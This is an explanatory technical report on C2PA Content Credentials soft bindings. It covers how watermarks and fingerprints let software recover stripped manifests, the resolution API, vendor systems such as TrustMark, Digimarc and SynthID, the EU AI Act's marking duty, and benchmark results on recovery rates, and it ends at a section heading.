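# C2PA soft binding: recovering Content Credentials through watermarks and fingerprints

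## What a soft binding is and how C2PA records and registers it

Content Credentials are signed records of where a photograph, video, sound recording or document came from and how people and software have changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, writes the technical standard for them. In August 2024, C2PA (2024) said that the organisations with code in live use included the camera makers Leica, Sony and Nikon, along with Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

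Content Credentials are usually embedded in the media file, and an ordinary upload often destroys them. A C2PA soft binding lets software find a stored copy after the embedded one is lost. The binding is either an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint computed from the content.

### The manifest and the hard binding

The record is called a manifest. In *Content Credentials*, C2PA's main specification, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are individual statements, such as the camera model, the edits or a thumbnail of the picture. The claim lists them with a cryptographic hash of each, a short number that changes if even one bit of the assertion changes. The signature covers the claim, so anyone can check whether the claim or the assertions it lists have been altered.

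The hard binding is an assertion that ties the manifest to a specific file, which a valid signature alone doesn't do. It is a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes, excluding those that hold the manifest, because a hash can't cover a manifest that contains that same hash. Every standard manifest has exactly one hard binding. A validator recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the manifest belongs to this file and the hashed bytes haven't changed since signing.

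Comparing hashes only works for exact copies. Saving a JPEG at slightly lower quality changes its bytes, so the comparison fails even though the picture looks the same. The failure doesn't show whether the file was harmlessly processed or altered by a forger. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because the phone creates a new file from only what is on the display. Social media platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads, and many also remove the metadata, including the manifest, which leaves no hash to compare. C2PA's early guidance treated this loss as routine on platforms that don't support the standard, and noted that users may see no change in the picture.

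### Watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA defines a soft binding as a content identifier that is either "not statistically unique, such as a fingerprint" or embedded in the content as an invisible watermark. "Not statistically unique" means that more than one file can produce the same value. This is deliberate, because a resized copy should produce the same value as the original. It also makes false matches possible, where a lookup ties content to a manifest that belongs to something else. C2PA adds that software computes a soft binding from the digital content (the pixels or the sound), not from the raw bits of the file.

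A watermark changes the content, ideally imperceptibly, so the publisher has to embed it before release, and copies already in circulation stay unmarked. The publisher must also embed it before signing, because the hard binding covers the marked pixels. The finished manifest doesn't exist at that point, so the watermark can't contain its hash and usually contains an identifier chosen in advance instead.

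That identifier, the watermark's payload, is often small. Every manifest has a unique name built around a 128-bit number, which is too long for some watermarks to hold. In C2PA's register of algorithms, the company BlockFact describes a 32-bit lookup key, enough for about 4.3 billion values. AIDR Studio describes a 40-bit payload that uses 8 bits for a fixed brand code and 32 for the clip. Finding a manifest from payloads like these requires the database that connects each key to a manifest.

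A fingerprint doesn't change the content, so an archive can compute one for a photograph taken decades ago or a picture that is already all over the internet. Finding a match requires an index in which somebody has registered the content, and the search must find close values as well as equal ones. For example, a text fingerprint from the company WritersLogic removes case, punctuation and spacing, reduces the text to 256 bits, and treats two texts as the same if at most 32 of those bits differ. An unregistered text also produces 256 bits, so the fingerprint alone doesn't show whether a search will find a match. A watermark is more convenient in this respect because detecting one suggests that a lookup may be worthwhile.

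Watermarks and fingerprints both still require a copy of the manifest to be kept in a manifest repository, an online database that returns manifests on request. C2PA calls a credential "durable" if it can be found again this way, and a single soft binding is enough. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that publishes open-source tools for the standard, uses the word for a signed manifest, watermark and fingerprint together. Its reasoning is that they fail in different circumstances. Heavy compression may destroy a watermark but leave the fingerprint close enough to match, while a fingerprint search that returns several near-identical pictures may need the watermark's identifier to choose among them.

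C2PA forbids the use of a soft binding as a hard binding. If a forger paints smoke over a ship in a watermarked press photograph of a harbour, a robust watermark survives the edit. A lookup then returns the original photograph's manifest, which is genuine and validly signed, and nothing in the match reveals the smoke. Because the watermark can survive forgery as well as harmless changes such as recompression, its presence does not show that the image is unaltered. To detect the smoke, a reader has to compare the picture with the original or with the manifest's thumbnail, if there is one.

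### The assertion, field by field

The signer records a soft binding in an assertion with the label `c2pa.soft-binding`. A manifest may have several of them, or none. Suppose a broadcaster releases a 90-second clip with one identifier in the first minute and another in the remainder. Its assertion might look like this (the algorithm is invented):

```
{
  "alg": "com.example.seamark.1",
  "name": "watermark in the picture track",
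  "blocks": [
    {
      "scope": { "timespan": { "start": 0, "end": 60000 } },
      "value": h'00a41f7c'
    },
    {
      "scope": { "timespan": { "start": 60001, "end": 90000 } },
      "value": h'00a41f7d'
    }
  ]
}
```

The `alg` field names the algorithm and its version, starting with the owner's domain name with its parts in reverse order. Each item in `blocks` pairs a `scope` with a `value`. The scope identifies the part of the content the value applies to, either as a time span in milliseconds or as a region, such as part of an image. The `scope` field is required but may be empty. In this example, the two blocks let someone who has only the last twenty seconds of the clip match that part on its own.

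The `value` is a string of bytes in a format the algorithm's owner chooses. It holds a payload for a watermark, or a code or vector for a fingerprint. General-purpose C2PA software can copy the value and pass it on, but needs the owner's documentation to interpret it. Optional fields hold the algorithm's parameters (`alg-params`), a human-readable description (`name`), and padding. Another optional field, `bindingMetadata`, lets the signer add contact details or notes for a particular workflow, but validators should not rely on it when they check a match.

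The specification is inconsistent in places. A comment in the schema allows `alg` to be absent, with a default taken from the claim, but the normative text requires the field. The requirement applies, since C2PA declares such comments non-normative. C2PA's worked example gives the algorithm as `phash`, which has no domain and is not in the register. The example also fills in a `url` field that C2PA elsewhere forbids in new manifests. Google's (2026) code schema for version 2.4 of the standard has the same core fields, requires `alg`, and leaves `region` commented out.

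A manifest can also record a watermark in its actions assertion, which lists what people and software did to the content. Version 2.0 of the standard added an action named `c2pa.watermarked`, and version 2.3 introduced "fine-grained watermarking actions", according to C2PA's change notes. An action records that somebody inserted a watermark, but the soft-binding assertion contains the algorithm and the value to search with, so a reader has to check that assertion to learn whether the watermark can be used to find a manifest.

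### The algorithm list

An algorithm name helps only if other software recognises it, so C2PA keeps a public algorithm list as a machine-readable file on GitHub. According to C2PA's *Soft Binding Algorithm List*, a developer applies to add an algorithm by pull request (a proposed change to the file), which C2PA's Technical Working Group approves and merges.

Each entry in C2PA's list of soft binding algorithms must have a number, a unique algorithm name, a type (`watermark` or `fingerprint`), the kinds of media it applies to, a description, a date, a contact address and a link to an information page. It may also give addresses where software can send a lookup. Each version of an algorithm needs its own entry. C2PA retires an algorithm by marking its entry as deprecated. New manifests must not use it after that, and C2PA discourages lookups with it. The owner can put anything on the information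 page. Entries have no field for error rates, test results or resistance to attack.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends, but does not require, that a signer use a listed algorithm. It says that the algorithm's name "should" be among those on the list. Under the convention for technical standards that C2PA follows, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while "shall" marks an obligation. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer page, *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms*, is therefore too strong when it says that the specification "requires" a listed algorithm. The introduction to C2PA's *Soft Binding Algorithm List* uses "should" in one version and "may" in another.

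Under the C2PA standard, software that searches for a missing manifest "shall" use algorithms from the list. A signer can record a watermark made with an unlisted algorithm without breaking a rule, but software that follows the standard will not use that algorithm to search. For most publishers, this probably makes a listed algorithm a requirement in practice, since a soft binding is meant for strangers to use.

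On 4 November 2026, C2PA's list had 57 entries, 48 of them watermarks and 9 fingerprints, and none was marked as deprecated. The entries are less varied than the total suggests, because Adobe has seven, WritersLogic six and ContentLens five. Three companies have also each registered, under different names, their own deployment of VideoSeal, a watermark from Meta's researchers. Separate entries make some sense because each company keeps its own records, even though the same decoder can recover all three payloads. No entry has a Google name, so Google's SynthID watermark is not on the list.

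Only nine entries give a lookup address, and they share six services. One belongs to DeepMark, which warns in its entry that the service is a demonstration and signs with test certificates, so its signatures will not validate. Digimarc, Adobe and Microsoft list no address, so software that decodes one of their watermarks must get the address for sending the result from another source.

### A file hash on the list

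One entry, `com.joinmonolith.sha256`, does not fit C2PA's own definition. The company Monolith entered it on 29 July 2026 as a fingerprint for images, video, audio, text and other files. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash, the same kind of function that hard bindings use. In Monolith's customer walkthrough, *Try it for real*, the browser reduces a file's bytes to 256 bits. The sample code in Monolith's *C2PA in your stack with a single API call* runs the ordinary command-line tool `shasum` on a PNG image.

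SHA-256 is designed so that two different files practically never share a value, which makes the value statistically unique. Nobody embeds it in the content. It is computed from the raw bits, and C2PA contrasts soft bindings with values computed that way. Recompressing the image once makes the lookup fail, just as it makes the hard binding fail.

The service can still be useful because someone with an unaltered copy of a registered file, such as an archive or a design document with no embedded manifest, can find its manifest by exact hash. C2PA's glossary allows searching a manifest repository with any content binding, hard or soft. Monolith also computes a perceptual hash for images, which changes little when the picture changes little and would fit the definition of a fingerprint. But the listed name and description mention only SHA-256.

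The working group's approval gives an algorithm an unambiguous name, an accountable owner and a declared type, which may be wrong, so it should not be taken as a technical endorsement. Anyone who wants to know whether a listed watermark survives a screenshot has to find tests of that watermark. Checks on the form of entries also seem light. The version 2.3 schema allows an entry to state its media types in one of two ways but not both, and ten of the 57 entries use both, though a later schema may permit this.

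### How the system took shape

Soft binding is about as old as the standard, whose first version C2PA released in December 2021. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, a companion to that version, already discussed lookups for manifests that had become "decoupled" from their files. It also recommended telling creators about the privacy risk that a lookup might return an earlier manifest containing information someone had since redacted. C2PA listed the soft binding among its standard assertions in version 1.1, released in September 2022.

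The early versions lacked a common way to use soft bindings. The first six entries on the algorithm list date from 17 May 2024: three from Adobe and one each from Digimarc, the broadcasting standards body ATSC and the group behind the International Standard Content Code. With version 2.1, in September 2024, C2PA published a "proposed API", a web interface for finding a manifest from a soft binding. Digimarc, which sells watermarking and so had a commercial interest, presented the interface, the list, and the watermarking action and assertion as the building blocks that brought watermarks into the standard. For version 2.2, in May 2025, C2PA expanded the interface document with worked examples, including a news photograph that loses its manifest when someone takes a screenshot of it. The same version gave editing software a way to record that it had recovered a manifest through a soft binding.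 Version 2.3 added rules for checking a recovered manifest against the soft binding that led to it.

Registration has sped up since. The list gained 12 entries in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 32 in the first ten months of 2026. Regulation explains at least a little of this increase. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, and ImmoStory and AIDR Studio both describe their watermarks, in their entries of October 2026, as the second layer of marking for that article.

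## How a stripped manifest is looked up, and what Digimarc, TrustMark and SynthID each provide

In C2PA's first use case for recovery, a picture by a photojournalist, Alice, loses its manifest on a social network, where a reader, Bob, comes across it. C2PA published the example with its specification of the Soft Binding Resolution API, the web interface for looking up lost manifests. Version 1.1.0 of the interface, which belongs to version 2.3 of the standard, has five addresses to which software can send requests.

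### Embedding, signing and storing

Alice's camera and her editing program each add a manifest. Some platforms strip manifests, so the editing program also embeds an invisible watermark before it signs the finished picture. She could instead add the watermark later with a vendor's tool, but this would break the existing hard binding, so the tool would have to sign another manifest.

A copy of the manifest then goes into a manifest repository. The Resolution API does not cover this step, because all five of its addresses are for searching and reading. Each repository sets its own procedure for accepting manifests, so a publisher that changes repositories has to rework its uploading software, though readers' software can stay the same.

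Some creators skip the storing step. Adobe says its tools let creators embed credentials in the file, store them in Adobe's public cloud, or do both. If Alice only embeds hers, the social network deletes the only published copy, and a watermark can't recover it.

### Detecting the watermark and sending a query

When Bob opens the picture, his browser or news app runs a watermark decoder on it to get the identifier. The software can then search in one of three ways.

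The first is `/matches/byBinding`, which searches by value. The request must contain the algorithm's name and the value in base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as ordinary characters. If Alice's watermark used the invented algorithm `com.example.seamark.1` with the payload `00a41f80`, Bob's software would send:

```
GET /matches/byBinding?alg=com.example.seamark.1&value=AKQfgA==
```

A GET request puts everything in the web address, which suits a short payload. Some fingerprints are too long for that, so the client can send the same two fields in the body of a POST request. Either way, the repository receives only the value, not the picture.

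With `/matches/byContent`, the client uploads the file and the service detects the watermark or computes the fingerprint. This helps when Bob's software has no decoder for the watermark or can't compute the fingerprint. The client may name the algorithm to use, and may add a second algorithm and value as a hint.

The third address, `/matches/byReference`, is optional. The client sends a link and the file's size, and the service downloads the file. C2PA recommends this only for files too large to upload, such as long videos, because attackers could abuse it, for example by linking to a machine inside the service's own network and using the server to reach it. C2PA therefore tells services to refuse links that don't use HTTPS and files that are larger than the client declared or of a different type.

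All three searches return a list of matches, which may be empty and is limited to ten by default. Each match contains a manifest identifier. It may also contain an `endpoint`, the address of the service that holds the manifest, and a `similarityScore` from 0 to 100. The score is mainly useful for fingerprints, where close matches are normal. C2PA defines only 0, the weakest possible match, and 100, the strongest, so a score of 80 may mean different things on different services.

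### Fetching and displaying the manifest

Bob's software now sends the identifier to `/manifests/{manifestId}` to retrieve the missing manifest. By default, this endpoint returns the whole manifest store, which contains all the manifests the file had accumulated. For Alice's picture, these include the camera's manifest and the editing program's. The software can instead request only the active manifest, which is the most recent one.

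The signature on the recovered manifest still validates, because nobody has altered the stored copy. The hard binding fails if the social network has re-encoded the picture, so Bob's software has to rely on the soft binding. It checks that the recovered manifest records the same soft binding that it found in the picture. It can then display Alice's Content Credentials and label them as recovered.

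In another of C2PA's use cases, Bob's browser shows the Content Credentials pin, the standard's small "CR" icon, as soon as it detects a watermark from the algorithm list. It fetches the manifest only when Bob clicks, so the pin appears before the browser has checked whether a manifest exists.

Companies can also use these steps internally. C2PA describes a firm whose older production software strips manifests. The firm watermarks a freelancer's picture on arrival and stores its manifest in a private repository. At the last stage of production, newer software reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and adds it to the published version's manifest as an ingredient (a record of source material). The public can then trace the picture back to the freelancer without access to the firm's repository.

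### Finding the right repository

In Alice's case, C2PA assumes that Bob has set up his software to query well-known repositories, such as those of large news organisations and watermark vendors. This becomes laborious as the number of repositories grows. The specification also protects searching and fetching with access tokens, so Bob's software may need to register with each service.

C2PA's fourth use case is a federated alternative. Alice stores her manifest in any repository and registers her watermark with a directory service, which maps it to one or more locations. Bob's software queries the directory, reads the `endpoint` in the response, and fetches the manifest from there. If the response has no `endpoint`, the manifest is at the service that sent the response. A client can also query `/services/supportedAlgorithms` on any service to find out which algorithms it supports.

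Bob's software must still know of a suitable directory, and the use case leaves open who would run one. C2PA's algorithm list could direct software to the right service, but few of its entries give a lookup address.

Before looking up a manifest, the software has to know which watermark decoder to run. Trying dozens on every picture would be slow, and some are proprietary. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a partial solution that Adobe and Digimarc have demonstrated. The picture carries two watermarks. One contains the identifier that leads to the manifest. The other, made with Adobe's open-source TrustMark, is a "signpost" that identifies the technology used for the first. The browser reads the signpost with freely available code, loads the right decoder, and then contacts the company concerned.

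The two companies tested this with their own browser extensions. In Digimarc's 2026 webinar *Beyond the spec*, its chief technology officer, Tony Rodriguez, said Digimarc's extension already supported the TrustMark signpost. But he described signposting more generally as a subject of "active conversation", so other vendors can't yet count on finding a signpost.

### TrustMark and Adobe's lookup service

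TrustMark is an image watermark that embeds a 100-bit codeword. Some of those bits let the decoder repair bits that compression or resizing has flipped. One common mode leaves 61 bits for data, while Adobe's published example uses weaker error correction and leaves 68. Both are too short to hold a manifest's name, so the payload serves as a database key.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents the lookup for developers. The client first decodes the watermark with the TrustMark library, which is available in Python, Rust and JavaScript. It writes the 68 bits out as a string of ones and zeros, puts `2*` in front, and encodes the result in base64. It then uploads the image with a request of this form:

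```
POST /matches/byContent
     ?alg=com.adobe.icn.dense
     &hintAlg=com.adobe.trustmark.P
     &hintValue=MioxMDAx...
```

The main algorithm in this request, `com.adobe.icn.dense`, is Adobe's image fingerprint, and the watermark is only the hint. Adobe's documented lookup therefore uses both kinds of soft binding, and the service receives the whole image even though the client has already decoded an identifier.

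Adobe's sample response contains one match, with a manifest identifier and an `endpoint` on a different Adobe server, from which the client downloads the manifest store. The developer can also open the result on Adobe's Inspect page. Ordinary readers can instead use Adobe's Chrome extension, which reads both embedded credentials and invisible watermarks.

Software written from C2PA's specification alone would have problems with a few details of the service. The `2*` prefix is Adobe's convention, so developers have to learn it from Adobe, and they also need an Adobe API key. The sample response gives the similarity score as `null`, but C2PA's schema requires a whole number when the field is present, so a strict client could reject the response.

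The service searches the manifests in Adobe's cloud. Because TrustMark is open source, another company can embed it and keep the manifests elsewhere, where Adobe's search would miss them. Recognising a TrustMark watermark is therefore not enough to identify the repository that holds the manifest.

### Digimarc

Digimarc has sold watermarking for about three decades. Its `com.digimarc.validate.1` is the first entry on C2PA's algorithm list and covers images, video, audio and text. On its current product page, Digimarc offers embedding for images, video and audio, and the watermark links to "cloud-based credentials".

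As in Alice's case, the watermark's identifier refers to a manifest that Digimarc's service holds, and a decoder reads the identifier and retrieves the manifest through the Resolution API. Digimarc said in *C2PA 2.1* (2024) that it was building this on Validate, its product for protecting digital assets. Its public decoder is an open-source Chrome extension. Rodriguez demonstrated it on a picture on X, which had stripped the manifest. The extension found the watermark, fetched the manifest and displayed it with the word "recovered" and the signer's name.

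The US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, uses the system for the pictures it posts on social media. According to Rodriguez, Facebook was the embassy's main channel to the public, and people were circulating altered embassy photographs and fully AI-generated pictures there. Digimarc watermarked the genuine pictures and set up a mobile web page where anyone can submit an image. In one example, the page identified an embassy photograph as altered, and Rodriguez pointed out that someone had changed the book a woman was holding. Since a watermark can survive such an edit, the page must also have compared the picture with a stored original or a fingerprint. The account comes from the vendor and includes no figures on how many people use the page or how often its results are correct.

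Digimarc is also selling recovery to companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, it announced a server that lets agents sign files, verify them and retrieve their provenance records (Digimarc, 2026). The server works with the company's Illuminate platform and was open only to selected partners at launch. A watermark can be added for workflows where a file may lose its metadata.

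### SynthID and the two public detectors

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated media. People can check a file for it in Gemini, Search and Chrome, or in a separate portal called SynthID Detector (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). Google had limited the portal to selected testers since 2025. It opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The portal covers media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google DeepMind says Apple will follow.

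*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the portal's help text that the result shows whether the portal detected a watermark. If it did, an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. For video and audio, the portal also marks the segments that contain the watermark. Google does not describe a manifest identifier in the result or a way to use the result to request a manifest.

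OpenAI adds both a SynthID watermark and a C2PA manifest to the images its tools generate. Its public verification page accepts images, audio and PDFs, and OpenAI says the page looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a developer interface that reports the two results separately. The C2PA result gives the issuer and the manifest's validity, and may add the model and the time of generation. The SynthID result gives the outcome and has fields for the model and time, either of which may be empty.

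If a platform strips the manifest from an OpenAI image but leaves the watermark readable, the C2PA result is `not_present` and the SynthID result is `detected`. The response contains no manifest identifier or repository address, and OpenAI documents no further request that would supply them. So neither company documents a way to get from a SynthID watermark to a manifest, though either could build one if the watermark carried a suitable identifier and the company kept the manifests. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* gives SynthID the narrower role of preserving "a signal when metadata does not survive".

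In another of C2PA's use cases, a graphic designer uses an AI tool and manual edits to make a picture of a monument destroyed by a flood, and somebody posts a screenshot of it as news. If the watermark points to a manifest, a reader can learn which tool made the picture, what the designer changed and who signed the record. A SynthID result would show only that AI was probably involved, which is enough to expose this hoax but not to establish how much of the picture came from AI. OpenAI warns that its watermark doesn't reveal whether the model only edited something a user had uploaded.

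SynthID doesn't help with Alice's photograph, because a genuine camera picture produces "not detected", and so does a picture from an AI model that doesn't use SynthID. However, a watermark that reports only AI origin doesn't depend on a stored manifest, so it remains useful for as long as somebody operates a detector.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires synthetic audio, images, video and text to be marked so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The original Act set a single start date of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave systems already on the market more time. Dom Guinard of SSL.com, which issues digital certificates, said in Digimarc's webinar that this grace period ran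 until December.

The duty concerns whether AI produced or altered the content, which a watermark indicating AI origin can show without a manifest. The Act does not require providers to supply an edit history, name a creator or run a repository. It also doesn't apply to Alice's unaltered camera photographs, whose provenance a recovered manifest would establish. Guinard described C2PA as one way of complying and said the Act doesn't require it in all cases.

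OpenAI marks some of its output without manifest recovery. Its audio carries a SynthID watermark but no manifest. ChatGPT's text in the EU carries textGrain, a watermark that slightly shifts the model's random choice of words, and only approved organisations can use the detector. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, which it says exempts computer code and texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

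A provider can still choose a watermark that both identifies AI output and leads to its manifest. ImmoStory, which makes AI-generated property videos, embeds a 256-bit payload in each one. According to the company's entry on C2PA's algorithm list, the payload consists of a public 64-bit constant, the same in every video, and a 192-bit identifier for the individual video. The constant alone is enough to recognise a clip as ImmoStory's AI output, and the identifier is used to find its manifest.

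## How often watermarks and fingerprints lead back to the right manifest

A lookup finds the right manifest only if the watermark is still readable, or the fingerprint still close enough to match, after the processing that removed the embedded copy. Most published tests cover either watermarks or fingerprints, but *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests both under the same rules.

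To test watermarks, the researchers marked 85 images with random payloads, altered each image in 14 ways, and tried to read the payloads back. To test fingerprints, they built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings and searched it with altered copies of 2,000 of them. Every fingerprint search needs a threshold for how close a match must be, which the researchers set using pictures that had never been in the registry. They checked the threshold on a second group of such pictures, so a method couldn't score well by matching everything.

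All three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software, though the company made none of the methods they tested. They used only models that anyone can download, so they have no results for Digimarc or SynthID. The video watermark tests used just six 2.5-second clips. Product photographs, often on white backgrounds, also differ from the news pictures in C2PA's examples.

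### Watermarks after compression and cropping

TrustMark holds up well under ordinary compression. At its default strength, the Q variant returned the exact 61-bit payload from all 85 images after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing platforms. Across all 14 alterations, it returned the exact payload 85% of the time, about the rate that would be expected if the watermark failed after the two larger crops and survived everything else.

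TrustMark fails when a crop keeps only 70% of each side, or about half the area. Its decoder then gets 59.8% of the bits right, compared with 50% for guessing. If the crop keeps only half of each side, TrustMark does no better than guessing. After the same crop, PixelSeal, an open watermark with a 256-bit payload, still gets 82.6% of the bits right at a slightly reduced strength. The Watermark Anything Model (WAM) gets 96.4%. WAM estimates pixel by pixel where the watermark is, so it can read a message from a small part of the picture.

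These percentages overstate how useful the watermarks are for a lookup, because even one wrong bit produces a different database key. On average, about 45 of PixelSeal's 256 bits are wrong at 82.6% accuracy, and about one of WAM's 32 bits is wrong even at 96.4%. PixelSeal has no error correction. At the same reduced watermark strength, it got 98.8% of individual bits right after JPEG compression but recovered all 256 bits from only 31.8% of images. At its default strength, it recovered all 256 bits from 76.5% of images.

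All of those compressed images passed an easier test, in which the software already has a candidate payload and checks whether at least 167 of the 256 bits match it. This test helps confirm a manifest someone has already found. Software that starts with only a stripped picture has no candidate, so it needs either the exact key or a repository that can search for the nearest key.

### Why crops defeat some fingerprints

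Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the image fingerprints at a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million. That rate is the chance that a picture from outside the registry wrongly matches one particular picture in it. An altered copy counted as found only if its original ranked first and the score passed the threshold.

The best copy detector, which won a 2021 contest in finding altered images, found 75.5% of the copies. Its makers trained it on data licensed for non-commercial research, so a commercial service can't simply adopt it. DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image model without that restriction, found 65.0%. Meta's PDQ, a perceptual hash, found 49.5%. The 64-bit image code of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which is on C2PA's algorithm list, found 42.7%.

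Nearly all the methods cope well with compression, resizing and changes of colour, but they differ more on geometric changes such as cropping. PDQ shrinks the picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and records its broad patterns of light and dark as 256 bits. After a crop, the remaining part fills the whole grid, so the patterns move and many bits flip. When the crop kept 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first. ISCC, which uses a similar method on a 32-by-32 grid, ranked it first for 12% of pictures. DINOv2-S, a smaller version of DINOv2-B, ranked it first for 91%, because its description depends more on what the picture shows than on where light and dark areas fall.

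Screenshots are harder to match. When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first in only 18% of cases, and the hashes never did. The fingerprint describes the whole screen, most of which isn't the registered picture. This is a problem for C2PA, which uses a screenshot of a news photograph as a worked example of recovery. Cutting the picture out of the screenshot before searching might help.

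### Near-copies and the size of the registry

False matches are hard to avoid mostly because some pictures really do look alike. A catalogue may show the same artwork on cases for several phone models, or the same ring with different stones. The main results leave out many such pictures, because the researchers removed 6,015 near-copies from the registry and 486 from the pictures used to test for false matches.

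When they put these back and counted them as different products, detection fell from 62.5% to 19.4% for DINOv2-S and from 76.2% to 21.3% for the contest winner, at a threshold meant to let through 1% of unregistered pictures. To exclude the near-copies, the threshold has to rise so far that it also excludes most of the genuine altered copies. Including the near-copies made more difference than the choice of fingerprint.

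Adding a geometric check doesn't solve the problem. The researchers compared local details in each query with the stored original and required enough of them to line up. At the same limit on false matches in the calibration set, DINOv2-S found 60.9% of altered copies with the check and 61.2% without it. Images of two phone cases with the same artwork also line up very well, so a registry must either group variants under one entry or return several candidates, which the Resolution API allows.

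The number of false matches also grows with the size of the registry. If the registry holds *N* pictures and the false-match rate for each pair is *p*, a query with an unregistered picture produces *Np* false matches on average. For the benchmark's registry, that is 98,985 × 0.0000001, or about one false match per hundred queries. At the same rate, a registry of ten million pictures would produce one per query. The chance of at least one false match can't exceed *Np*, so for a registry of that size, a *p* below one in a billion would guarantee that the chance stays below 1%.

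The benchmark is too small to reliably measure performance at a false-match rate of one in a billion. Its 27,684 calibration queries make about 2.7 billion pairs with the registry, so that rate would mean fewer than three false matches, too few to set a reliable threshold. At one in a hundred million, the strictest rate the researchers report, DINOv2-S found 57.1% of altered copies. The 64-bit ISCC code found none, because at that rate even identical codes are not strong enough evidence of a match.

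### False detections and short payloads

Watermark decoders make a different mistake by sometimes reporting a watermark in an unmarked image. TrustMark's decoder reports a watermark whenever its error correction can turn the 100 bits it reads into a valid codeword, and the bits it reads from an unmarked image are sometimes close enough to a codeword for this to happen. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the decoders on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions: untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped. Depending on the TrustMark variant, the decoder reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9 to 15.3% of the images. The rate per decoding attempt was 2.1 to 4.4%.

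An accidental payload is very unlikely to lead to anyone's manifest. There are 2⁶¹ possible 61-bit payloads, or about 2.3 billion billion. If ten million are in use and accidental payloads are spread uniformly, the chance of hitting one is 10⁷ / 2⁶¹, about 4 in a trillion. The researchers didn't test this by comparing TrustMark's accidental payloads with registered keys, and the chance could be different if real pictures favour some payloads over others.

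A false "credentials found" signal is therefore much more likely than a wrong manifest. In the C2PA use case where a browser shows the "CR" pin as soon as it detects a watermark, a page with 50 unmarked pictures would show one or two false pins at the benchmark's rates, and a reader who clicked one would find no credentials. The browser could avoid this by checking that the key exists before it shows the pin, but this would require a request for each detection.

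Shorter payloads make it more likely that a key will match the wrong manifest. By the same arithmetic, a random 32-bit key has about a 1 in 430 chance of matching one of ten million registered keys. A 16-bit payload allows only 65,536 keys, so in a registry of ten million recordings, about 150 would share each key. AudioSeal and WavMark, two open audio watermarks, both carry 16 bits. When the benchmark assigned random AudioSeal keys to 200 recordings, two received the same key. AudioSeal's detector rarely gives false positives (one in 8,400 altered recordings from outside the registry), but in a large registry a correctly read key would still return a long list of candidates.

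### Using both together

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how much a fingerprint adds to a watermark by watermarking registered files, altering the marked copies, and trying both methods on each copy. The alterations were harsher than in the main watermark tests, so TrustMark's result is lower here.

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | Watermark succeeds | Fingerprint succeeds | At least one succeeds |
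|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images | TrustMark-Q | DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | AudioSeal | Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal | ISCC Video-Code, 64-bit | 92% (expected key only) | 62% | 92% |

For images, adding the second method raises coverage by seven or eight percentage points, to 69%. If the failures were independent, the pair would cover about 85%, so the two mostly fail on the same copies. TrustMark does better with noise, text overlays and changes of perspective, while DINOv2-S does better with padding, meme layouts and small rotations. Neither works after large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or screenshots. Reaching 69% requires software that always picks the right answer when the two disagree.

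For audio, most recoveries come from the fingerprint, Chromaprint. The AudioSeal watermark's exact key survived in only 24% of copies, and it added a useful share of recoveries mainly after telephone filtering and under loud background music. Chromaprint is good at recognising short excerpts, but neither method survived changes of pitch, tempo or speed.

The 92% figure for video measures how often a watermark matched an expected key, which is easier than finding the right key in a registry. Video Seal seldom recovered all 256 bits after compression, so the researchers counted a success when at least 167 bits matched. A random payload would pass that test against a given key less than once in a million tries, but in a registry of ten million keys it would match about six by chance. Requiring 176 matching bits would lower the rate to about one in a billion per key, if the bits of unmarked videos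 behave like coin tosses. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the 92% would pass that stricter test. The fingerprint results are uncertain too, because thresholds meant to accept 1% of unregistered videos accepted 3.2 to 6.8%.

### Which version to fingerprint

Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting, because embedding a watermark alters the picture. In the benchmark, adding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC code so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals. The figure was 17.7% with the copy detector SSCD, 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 0.3% with PDQ.

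Kazempourradi and colleagues trace ISCC's problem to its first step, which trims away plain borders. On a product photograph with a white background, the watermark adds faint variations to the white, so the software trims a different amount and computes the code from a differently framed picture. Photographs without plain borders should be less affected.

ISCC's detection of altered copies fell from 47% to 19% when the registry held the fingerprint of the unmarked version rather than the published, watermarked one. A registry should therefore store the watermarked version's fingerprint. A publisher that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should compute the fingerprint after embedding the watermark and before signing.

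### Damage from AI editing

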